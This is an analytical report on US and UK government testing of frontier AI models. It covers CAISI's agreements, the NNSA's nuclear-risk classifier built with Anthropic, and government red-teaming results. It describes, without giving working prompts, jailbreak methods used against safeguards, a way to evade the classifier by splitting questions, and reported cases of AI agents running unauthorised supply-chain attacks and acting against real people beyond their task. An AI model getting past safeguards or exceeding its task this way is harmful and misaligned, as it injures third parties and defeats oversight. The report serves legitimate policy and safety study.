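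CAISI can also test public models whose developers have not signed an agreement with it. Its published comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models was based on nine widely used public benchmarks and an internal programming test, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A capable private laboratory could have done most of that testing.

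According to Reuters, the New York Times reported in June 2026 that Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement to share its models voluntarily, and that officials were pressing it by email to join. Meta had launched its Muse Spark model in April. A Meta spokesperson said the company shared the administration's goals, was working through the details and expected to reach an agreement (Quartz, 2026).

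Meta's case suggests that access to government expertise was not enough to bring in every large developer quickly. Two of its rivals had accepted the same offer nearly two years earlier. Officials then had to add pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that in August, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia were among the companies that agreed at a White House meeting to a separate voluntary framework for government reviews. Joining that framework did not by itself make either company a party to the arrangement with CAISI that the taskforce supports.

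### What the public cannot see

The government had not published the text of the agreements or the framework that companies accepted in August. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted in May that the taskforce had not disclosed its benchmarks. NIST's announcements give no budget for the taskforce and no results from its joint exercises.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A published set of nuclear questions would help the wrong people and would soon end up in models' training data, which would make the test useless. A developer may also be more candid if it knows that its model's weaknesses won't appear in a government report. These reasons don't justify keeping secret the taskforce's budget, its full list of members, or how many of the 40 evaluations used classified information.

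Secrecy increased in 2026. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal account. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser about the reported halt (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). By September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the administration's testing framework. Hale reported criticism that the agencies had revealed very little about how they test advanced models (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026).

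A developer can still receive private feedback during a halt in publication, so the halt need not reduce the benefit of cooperating. But it makes that benefit harder for others to check, because almost all the public evidence about the quality of the government's help now has to come from the companies that receive it.

### Where the chain can break

The exchange works only if a developer, CAISI and at least one agency with relevant secrets all cooperate, and none of them can compel the others. A developer can stay out, as Meta has. One that has signed an agreement may still provide a model too late, or with its safeguards intact.

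An agency may fail to provide people, because the scientists who can judge an answer about warheads have other work and the taskforce depends on their employers to lend them. CAISI could cite Biden's order when it asked for help. Since the repeal, an agency that is short of staff can more easily put its own projects first, particularly now that Trump has told the Energy Department and the NSA to build their own partnerships with AI companies. Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the executive order of June 2026 gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

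CAISI itself may be the weakest part of the arrangement. It had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, Axios reported. The White House has also asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, so a developer might hesitate to hand over a list of its model's weaknesses without knowing who would read it.

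A dispute between a developer and one agency could also disrupt its work with the others. In March 2026 the White House banned Claude from military use after Anthropic tried to limit its use for surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. The Defense Department is a founding member of the taskforce, yet two months later the government described its testing partnership with Anthropic as ongoing. The agreement evidently survived the dispute, but nobody has said whether Defense Department staff were still testing Anthropic's models.

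If CAISI failed, a developer would not necessarily lose access to the government's expertise, because it could approach the agencies directly. Anthropic's work with the NNSA began four months before the company signed with CAISI and seven months before the taskforce existed. CAISI can make this contact easier to arrange, especially for a company that needs several agencies at once. But it has limited leverage of its own, because the secrets belong to agencies that a developer can reach without it.

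## What happened when the nuclear agency tested Claude?

Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spent about a year trying to make Anthropic's Claude models misbehave on a secure government system. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that the company's staff could lawfully read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier to detect people seeking help with nuclear weapons. The classifier did well in a small test, but the test included too few harmless questions to show how often it would flag innocent users. The agency's findings about Claude itself are still secret.

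### A year of testing behind closed doors

Anthropic dates the formal partnership to February 2024, and the testing began that April. Axios reported that the NNSA first tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme that was due to run until February 2025. NNSA staff tried to use the models for purposes such as developing weapons. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, said such testing should also cover radiological risks, which include bombs that scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

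In a top-secret setting, the testers could build questions around Restricted Data, but the same secrecy limits what Anthropic can learn from the tests. The NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, so its engineers can't read the model's worst answers to work out what went wrong, as they could after an ordinary test.

Anthropic did not publish the pilot's findings, but it told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. Anthropic and the agency later built a safeguard together, perhaps because the testers had found something worrying, or perhaps because they had found very little but wanted a safeguard in place before more capable models arrived.

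### A list that Anthropic could read

The NNSA could not hand over its test results, because an explanation of why an answer was dangerous might itself be classified. Instead, it used the red-teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, which distinguish potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic said the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to use it.

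Anthropic's engineers can build a classifier to detect a topic without knowing which problem in a weapons programme makes that topic important, just as a customs officer can stop shipments of a certain grade of metal without knowing which part of a weapon is made from it.

But a list of indicators can also reveal sensitive information, because it shows which topics the government considers worth watching. The NNSA had good reason to describe a topic vaguely or leave it out if naming it would hint at a secret. The classifier may therefore be weakest on some of the most sensitive questions. The agency also can't easily take the list back, which affects its later bargaining power over Anthropic.

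Anthropic had information of its own to protect. Nuclear experts could have tested the classifier most realistically by sorting through real conversations, but that would have meant showing users' private chats to a government agency. The two sides used synthetic data instead, meaning prompts that Anthropic generated for the test. The process had four steps:

1. The NNSA supplied example prompts along with its indicators.
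2. Anthropic used the examples to generate hundreds of new prompts, some concerning and some benign.
3. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA.
4. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the labels that the prompts should have received. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts and that a company spokesperson confirmed they were generated to protect privacy. The NNSA could check the classifier without reading anyone's conversations, and Anthropic could benefit from the agency's judgement even though it didn't see all the classified information behind it.

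The method measures how well the classifier agrees with the NNSA's idea of a dangerous prompt, but real weapons-builders may not write that way. Someone who expected monitoring could split a design problem into twenty questions that each looked like coursework. A set of prompts generated from the agency's examples would contain such questions only if somebody had thought to include them, so adding more prompts of the same kind would not fix this weakness.

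### How much can 300 prompts prove?

Anthropic reported that in its preliminary test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

The classifier wrongly passed the remaining 5.2% of the harmful prompts as benign. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally gave this figure as the share of benign conversations labelled harmful, but the outlet later published a correction. A false positive, in which the classifier flags a harmless conversation, may inconvenience a physics student or bring the student under suspicion, whereas a miss lets a potentially dangerous request through.

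A weapons-builder who needs many conversations gives a classifier with a 5.2% miss rate more chances to catch them. If its misses were independent, it would miss two conversations in a row only about 0.3% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a person who happens to phrase questions in a way the classifier doesn't recognise will probably go on doing so.

The published percentages also reveal roughly how many prompts of each kind Anthropic used. Since there were no false positives, every error was a missed harmful prompt. These misses made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so the harmful share of the test was

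3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%.

In a set of 300, that would be about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 80 benign ones.

"Zero false positives" therefore means no mistakes on about 80 benign prompts. If the classifier flags a proportion *r* of all benign conversations, the chance that it would get 80 benign prompts right in a row is (1 − *r*)^80. When *r* is 3.7%, that chance is about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test can therefore rule out false-positive rates above about 3.7%, but not lower ones. The true rate could easily be far below 3.7%, or even close to zero.

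The detection rate is somewhat more reliable because it was measured on more prompts. Still, sampling error alone means the true miss rate could be between about 3% and 9%.

These calculations favor the classifier because they are based on the assumption that the test prompts were new to it and unrelated to one another. Anthropic refined the classifier after feedback from the NNSA, and Axios reported that the company used the synthetic prompts for both training and testing. If the same prompts served both purposes, the scores are probably too high. A tester also learns less from 80 prompts based on the same set of examples than from 80 questions written independently by different people.

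Anthropic's results also don't show how much the classified expertise helped. To find out, the company could have built a second classifier with university nuclear engineers, using only public knowledge, and run both on the same prompts. If the second classifier had missed many of the prompts that worried the NNSA, that would have been strong evidence that the government had expertise Anthropic couldn't get elsewhere. The agency's list would have been convenient but not necessary if the second classifier had done nearly as well.

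### False alarms when real threats are rare

Almost three quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but hardly any Claude users who mention nuclear physics are trying to build a bomb. An alarm is therefore more likely to be false in real use than it was in the test.

Imagine a million conversations on nuclear subjects, of which 100 are harmful. Both numbers are invented, and the real share of harmful conversations could be much smaller. With a detection rate of 94.8%, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. How useful its alarms were would then depend almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

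| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 95 | 0.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

At the highest false-positive rate consistent with the test results, only about one alarm in 390 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. To show a rate that low, a test with no false positives, like Anthropic's, would need about 30,000 benign prompts.

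Anthropic doesn't need the NNSA to write those prompts, because it has real traffic. Almost all of it is harmless, so the share of conversations the classifier flags would be a good estimate of the false-positive rate. When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, the company was already testing it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. Anthropic said the classifier performed well there, but did not publish the share it flagged.

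Anthropic did disclose false alarms. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic had said that finding zero false positives in its synthetic test suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Discussing the news falls outside those three groups, but it is an obvious harmless reason to talk about nuclear weapons, and the test evidently didn't prepare the classifier for it. The episode also suggests that the false-positive rate can jump from one week to the next, depending on the news.

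Anthropic handled these false alarms with a second check called hierarchical summarization, which looks at several flagged conversations together. The added context made it clear that people were discussing current events. A second check like this can make even a poor first filter workable. If it dismissed 99% of the 37,000 false alarms in the table's worst case, about 370 would remain, few enough for a small team to read. It would also have to keep the 95 real alarms.

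The acceptable error rate depends on what the company does after an alarm. If it only monitors conversations, a false alarm uses some computing and perhaps a reviewer's time, but if it blocks answers immediately, a false alarm stops a legitimate user, such as a reactor engineer, from getting an answer. Anthropic said the classifier could identify concerning queries in real time, but described the first deployment as monitoring.

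To show that the classifier could catch harmful material in practice, Anthropic reported that it had flagged prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fairer test than one in which they knew about the classifier. But the red-teamers' prompts were deliberately concerning, and a real weapons programme would try to sound harmless. Anthropic also can't count the real harmful requests that the classifier misses unless another safeguard catches them.

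### Does Claude know anything worth guarding?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, has a background in nuclear safety and is sceptical of the project. *Anthropic Has a Plan*, the institute's short note on WIRED's article about the classifier, summarises her argument that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and "security theater".

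Anthropic has publicly justified the work partly by arguing that, as models become more capable, it has to keep monitoring whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. On that view, a company should have a classifier ready before a model is capable enough to require one. The classifier could therefore be a sensible precaution even if Khlaaf is right about the Claude models of 2025.

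Her argument is strongest where a weapon depends on measurements that only governments have made, because a model can't recall test results that were never published. The argument is weaker where the danger lies in combining public facts, because a model might be able to work out a secret without having access to it. Howard Morland pieced together the workings of the hydrogen bomb this way.

Tests in another field, chemical weapons, support Khlaaf's view that training data limits what a model can do. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 had trouble producing new approaches to chemical weapons beyond the published literature, unless testers prompted it in specialised ways. The attack plans looked plausible on paper but depended on unvalidated physics and on steps that are hard to scale up.

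The same card describes a plant biology exercise in which pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three pairs that had one. The pairs took 16 hours to produce plans that expert graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. So a model can replace a good deal of specialist knowledge when the literature is open. The result doesn't carry over directly to nuclear weapons design, where the most important literature is closed, but much of a weapons programme is ordinary engineering.

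The NNSA can judge Khlaaf's claim unusually well because it can compare Claude's answers with the actual secrets. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic publishes the results, so the public can't tell whether the classifier guards against a real danger or a hypothetical one.

A classifier could have some value even if Claude's nuclear knowledge were poor, because it examines what people ask for, and a company might want to know that a user keeps requesting help with a bomb. But most nuclear engineers could spot a request that blatant. The NNSA's knowledge adds most when a dangerous question looks innocent, and such a question matters most if the model can answer it correctly. Khlaaf's objection therefore applies to both the need for the classifier and the value of the government's contribution.

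### Did other developers follow?

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so that any developer could use it as a blueprint for building similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

There is little public sign that other developers adopted Anthropic's safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) on nuclear security appeared in January, five months after Anthropic's announcement. It links to Anthropic's work as an example of a possible safeguard, but does not report that any other developer had adopted it. The forum was still unsure what further measures might be necessary, and whether AI companies or the nuclear industry should provide them.

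In 2025 the forum held a series of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where experts warned that progress on nuclear risks would be hard without access to highly classified information. The forum avoided this problem in its own research by setting weapons design aside and concentrating on civilian nuclear materials and facilities. The experts were most concerned about the theft of material that could be used in a nuclear device and sabotage that caused a massive release of radiation. AI might help an attacker work out a site's layout from public information, plan the attack or deceive the staff.

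Anthropic's classifier might not catch much of this. It is meant to flag weapons development while allowing discussions of nuclear energy, and a saboteur's question about a reactor's cooling system could easily look like one of those discussions. It is impossible to judge whether the NNSA's indicators cover such cases without seeing the indicators.

The Frontier Model Forum also argued that a malicious actor's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that knowledge is less of a barrier. It suggested that protecting nuclear sites better might therefore be more appropriate than focusing on what AI models can do.

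The forum can spread safety tests that are easy to share. According to Anthropic, major AI companies use it to share SecureBio's virology test. A company can run that test without a government's help. To copy the nuclear project in full, a company would need the NNSA to share its indicators and check the results, so the agency's time and willingness could limit how many developers take part. Other companies may also have decided that nuclear risk wasn't a priority, as OpenAI did when it stopped rating its models for it, or they may have built something similar without announcing it.

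### The nuclear tests in 2026

Anthropic stated in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. It relies on the NNSA and does not publish the results. The company depends on the agency more than the word "partnership" suggests, because it has no internal tests to compare with the agency's.

Anthropic's policy at the time nevertheless required it to judge whether its models could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It concluded that current models could not. The card supports the biological part of this conclusion with many pages of tests. Anthropic had only the NNSA's high-level metrics and guidance for the nuclear part, which readers of the card have to take on Anthropic's word.

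Anthropic's dispute with the government over military uses of Claude soon affected the partnership. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported on 6 March that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses" of Anthropic technology.

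The department had several projects involving Claude to review. Anthropic had announced a multi-year partnership to provide Claude and a team of engineers to the department's researchers, which could affect work at all 17 national laboratories. It had also introduced Claude at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The NNSA's tests of Claude were also at risk, because the agency can't test a model without using it. An order meant to punish Anthropic as a supplier could therefore have stopped the government from checking whether the company's models were dangerous.

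It isn't clear whether the NNSA kept testing Claude. Anthropic said in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that external groups, including government organisations, had tested the model for risks that included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It considered their results in its overall risk assessment. In describing this testing, it did not name the organisations or say which, if any, had looked at nuclear weapons.

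By then Anthropic had changed the policy behind these assessments. The April card was the first under the new policy, and its weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 uses the same two categories. The NNSA may still be testing Claude, but a worrying nuclear result would not by itself put a model over any weapons threshold in either card.

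## What have developers gained, and is that why they take part?

The NNSA's findings about Claude are secret, but OpenAI and Anthropic have described in some detail what government testers did for them in other fields. The testers broke through safeguards and took control of a product, and the companies fixed much of what the testers found. This work took skill and unusually deep access to the companies' systems, but hardly any of it seems to have required classified knowledge. Such knowledge is therefore probably not the main reason developers take part in most of this testing.

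### What the testers found in 2025

Both companies published their accounts on 12 September 2025. CAISI's best-known result concerned ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that a CAISI team found two new flaws that, under certain conditions, would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

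The team at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the version OpenAI had already released. The early access may have made the team faster, but it didn't prevent the flaws from reaching the public.

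From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. In response to more than a dozen detailed reports from the institute, OpenAI changed the product's engineering, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers. Some of the flaws the institute found were configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without alerting the moderation system.

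By the end, the British testers needed sophisticated techniques to beat the whole system, and they set off many alarms while developing an attack. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing one. The testers' special access also helped them find some failures that would have been much harder for an outsider to find.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses to detect jailbreaks. Government testers misled some versions with false context and got disguised requests past others. They also built software that automatically improves attacks, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Another universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of patching the single flaw.

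That restructuring is the best evidence in either account that the help was valuable, because a company is unlikely to rebuild a defence just to please its testers. But Anthropic didn't say which institute found the jailbreak, so it is hard to know how much credit the American testers deserve.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the two companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* both refer readers to the companies' posts for details. Press coverage was not much more independent. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* summarised the same posts and mistakenly attributed CAISI's early doubts about the ChatGPT Agent flaws to OpenAI's engineers.

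### Faster jailbreaks in 2026

The British institute's later results were less favourable to OpenAI. In April 2026, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, and it worked on every malicious request in the test, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI then updated the safeguards but gave the testers a wrongly configured version, so they couldn't check whether the final defences worked.

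The testers found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing before its July release, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar attacks.

These results don't necessarily mean that OpenAI's defences had become worse since 2025, because the earlier tests were about biology. Cyber safeguards are harder to design, since an engineer testing their own company's security may ask for much the same help as a criminal. On sets of difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught about 95% of the biological cases but only 81% of the cyber ones.

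OpenAI had little commercial reason to publish such results, which makes them more credible than its praise for the partnership. They also show that the benefit was limited, since OpenAI received a list of weaknesses to fix but no assurance that the testers would fail next time.

Government testers also measured what the models could do. CAISI tested both the launch version of GPT-5.5 and one that refused fewer cyber requests. Its specialists saw only a marginal improvement over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The British institute gave GPT-5.5 a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed it in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 never did. Such measurements help a company decide how strict its safeguards should be.

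Some findings are useful to a careful developer but awkward for its marketing. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra a significant step forward in alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. On 28 September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on.

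Testing of this kind can also go wrong. In August 2026 the British institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after restricting the agents' internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran. OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two of its outside testing partners in the same month. A developer that hands over a model with reduced safeguards therefore depends on the testers' security, whether they work for a government or a private firm.

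### Secrets or skill?

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak shows most clearly that the testers contributed expertise in making a well-defended model answer malicious requests. OpenAI supplied those requests, so the testers didn't need secret knowledge of what attackers want.

The institutes describe their own staff in similar terms. The British institute says its staff include experts in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack AI systems, and that its evaluations benefited from in-depth access to models, unpublished tools and details of safeguards. Developers could give the same access to anyone else they trusted.

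OpenAI gave similar access to four private organisations, which attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. They too could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI said it had dealt with all their findings before launch, but didn't say how many universal jailbreaks they found or how long each took. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the British team was better or simply got more attention in the system card.

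OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI strengthened its defences. The British team found universal jailbreaks in every round. This suggests that the team's skill was hard to replace with computing power, although OpenAI didn't publish the order of the tests, so some of the British successes may have come before the fixes.

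Private testers can also measure dangerous abilities. Security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6. SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities, including with a version trained to help without the usual refusals. These firms have also worked with the models repeatedly. OpenAI says its private jailbreak testers build up knowledge of its systems from one launch to the next, and both companies say that sustained work with government testers reveals more than a single evaluation. Any experienced tester therefore becomes somewhat hard to replace, with or without a security clearance.

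Secret knowledge may have helped the companies in ways they couldn't publish. An official who knew which targets a hostile state was pursuing could steer the testers towards certain questions without explaining why. Anthropic said the institutes had challenged its assumptions and identified where it might need more evidence for its threat models (its accounts of who might misuse a model and how), and classified intelligence would be useful for that. But Anthropic was willing to announce in general terms that the NNSA had tested Claude in a classified setting, and it could have mentioned secret help from the institutes in the same way.

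Even when a test requires secrets, the testers needn't work directly for an agency. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors of the government's standards for advanced models. These centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the department. This would give the government more testers but wouldn't give developers much of an alternative to working with the government, because the centres work under government sponsorship.

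### What the companies say they value

OpenAI says that working with governments lets it "tap into their national security expertise". Anthropic says that governments "bring unique capabilities to this work", and names cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling.

Both companies have reasons to flatter the institutes. They sell to governments, and they want a say in future rules and want customers to know that official experts have examined their products. Their praise is therefore weak evidence that the expertise is irreplaceable, particularly since both also use private testers.

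Anthropic says government security expertise helps testers evaluate attacks and defences when paired with expertise in machine learning. It also says public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding complex weaknesses. On this account, the government is one good source of specialists. In September 2025, OpenAI presented its British partnership alongside more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards.

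OpenAI also values testers with the "resources and incentives" to evaluate AI rigorously. A private firm may hesitate to embarrass a client that it hopes will hire it again, whereas a government institute doesn't need the developer's money. This independence may be very valuable to a company that wants people to believe its safety claims. It doesn't depend on classified information, though it loses much of its value if people think the testers answer to politicians.

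### Contracts, regulation, hackers and reputation

The prospect of winning government contracts doesn't explain the order in which companies joined. Microsoft, which has sold software to the US government for decades, signed with CAISI about 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic. It may have had less to test in 2024, when its main AI products relied on OpenAI's models. Anthropic's testing partnership with CAISI continued even after the company lost its military business in March 2026. Contracts may still give companies a reason to stay on good terms with officials.

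The desire to avoid regulation explains the later signatories' decisions better than the earlier ones'. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, when the White House was becoming more interested in testing and a month before Trump ordered a framework for early access to models. Meta agreed to the separate voluntary framework in August, after officials pressed it to share its models.

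The wish to prevent regulation explains the conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic less well. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick said CAISI would not regulate AI, and CyberScoop reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had retreated from his party's promise of binding safety rules in Britain. Companies cooperating only to prevent regulation could then have cut back, but OpenAI was meeting the British testers about once a week that summer. OpenAI may still have wanted to avoid state laws. It wants a single set of national rules, and it can offer federal testing in place of separate state requirements.

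By July 2026, companies also had to worry about informal pressure. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials had begun deciding which organisations could use new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. If the sources were right, developers had reason to stay on good terms with officials even when no new law was likely.

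Companies might also want help against spies and hackers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers could tell the government more about the AI systems they use internally and receive energy and better security in return. This proposal came from outside the major developers and doesn't show that any of them made such a trade. NIST did describe CAISI's work in 2025 as protecting private companies from AI security risks, including malicious hackers. But Trump's explicit offer of threat intelligence and help with vetting staff came in June 2026, after all five companies had signed.

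Still, OpenAI and Anthropic joined before Google and Microsoft, which are older and have large security departments. That order would make sense if developers wanted the government's help with security, but also if they wanted its skilled testers. xAI doesn't fit either explanation well, because it is younger than OpenAI and Anthropic but joined late.

Reputation probably mattered too. OpenAI lists "accountability and trust" among the benefits of outside analysis, and expects better security to increase the use of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had more to gain than most developers from a government's endorsement, since both present themselves as careful developers of a dangerous technology. The need for reassurance grew in the summer of 2026. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the administration finalized its cyber tests days after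 both companies disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

Reputation helps to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic signed early and publicised the work. The quality of the testing better explains why they gave so much access, because a company could get a flattering press release without meeting testers weekly or letting them read its monitors' reasoning.

### When Washington asked them to stop

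In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute before release. The two companies had to weigh the British testers' skill against their relations with the US government. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that officials wanted an American review to come first.

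The companies reportedly complied with the White House's request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, noted that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute twice in a month. The request may not explain the first refusal.

The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

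If the reports are right, the companies were willing to give up some of the most productive testing they had publicly described, at least for a few weeks. Good relations with Washington seem to have mattered more to them than British expertise did. The episode doesn't show how they would choose between Washington's favour and American expertise, because the same government offers both. CAISI and private firms could also still examine their models, so the companies didn't have to give up outside testing altogether. A longer ban might have met more resistance.

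### Evidence that would separate the motives

Five companies signing on two dates are too few to settle the question, especially as the president, the centre's mission and the models all changed between those dates. The companies' later choices could be more revealing:

| Main motive | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Classified knowledge | Testers with access to secrets find serious problems that equally skilled testers miss |
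| Testing skill | Developers give government teams less access once private firms match their results |
| Contracts | Cooperation increases before a major bid and declines after a company loses government business |
| Avoiding regulation | Cooperation declines once legislators have clearly ruled out new requirements |
| Help against spies and hackers | Developers share more with the agencies that give them useful threat intelligence |
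| Reputation | Developers give less access when they can't publicise the results |

The halt in CAISI's publications since June 2026 is only a partial test of the last motive, because developers can still describe CAISI's work in their own system cards.

OpenAI could test the value of the government's skill fairly easily, because it already gives government and private teams similar access. It would have to give both the same version of a model for the same number of hours, then publish how many universal jailbreaks each found and how many of those the other missed. Testing the value of the government's secrets would be harder. Two equally skilled teams would need to examine the same model, with only one seeing the relevant intelligence, and the government would have to let the developer publish at least the difference in their results.

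## How did the 2026 executive order change the exchange?

Before June 2026, a developer that let government specialists test its model received advice and decided for itself what to do with it. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, calling for a classified test of how well AI models can hack and a classified threshold for the results. Models that cross the threshold become "covered frontier models". The government can now use its secret knowledge to judge a model as well as to help the developer. Participation is still voluntary, but developers that take part may never be allowed to read the standard used to judge their models.

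### What the order provides

Section 3 of the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three agencies 60 days to set up the new arrangement: the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the section doesn't mention CAISI. Under Biden's memorandum, CAISI had led the unclassified cyber tests and the NSA had added classified ones.

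The agencies were to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a set of tasks that testers give to every model to compare the results. The agencies also had to choose the threshold and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with other officials, and readers interpret this differently. Read literally, it means the director sets the threshold. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, takes it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The Office of Senator Budd thought it let the director decide when to share assessments. These readings are compatible, and if all three are right, one official sets the threshold, decides which models pass it and decides when to share assessments with their developers.

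Trump also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Officials and the developer together choose these partners, which get the model early partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

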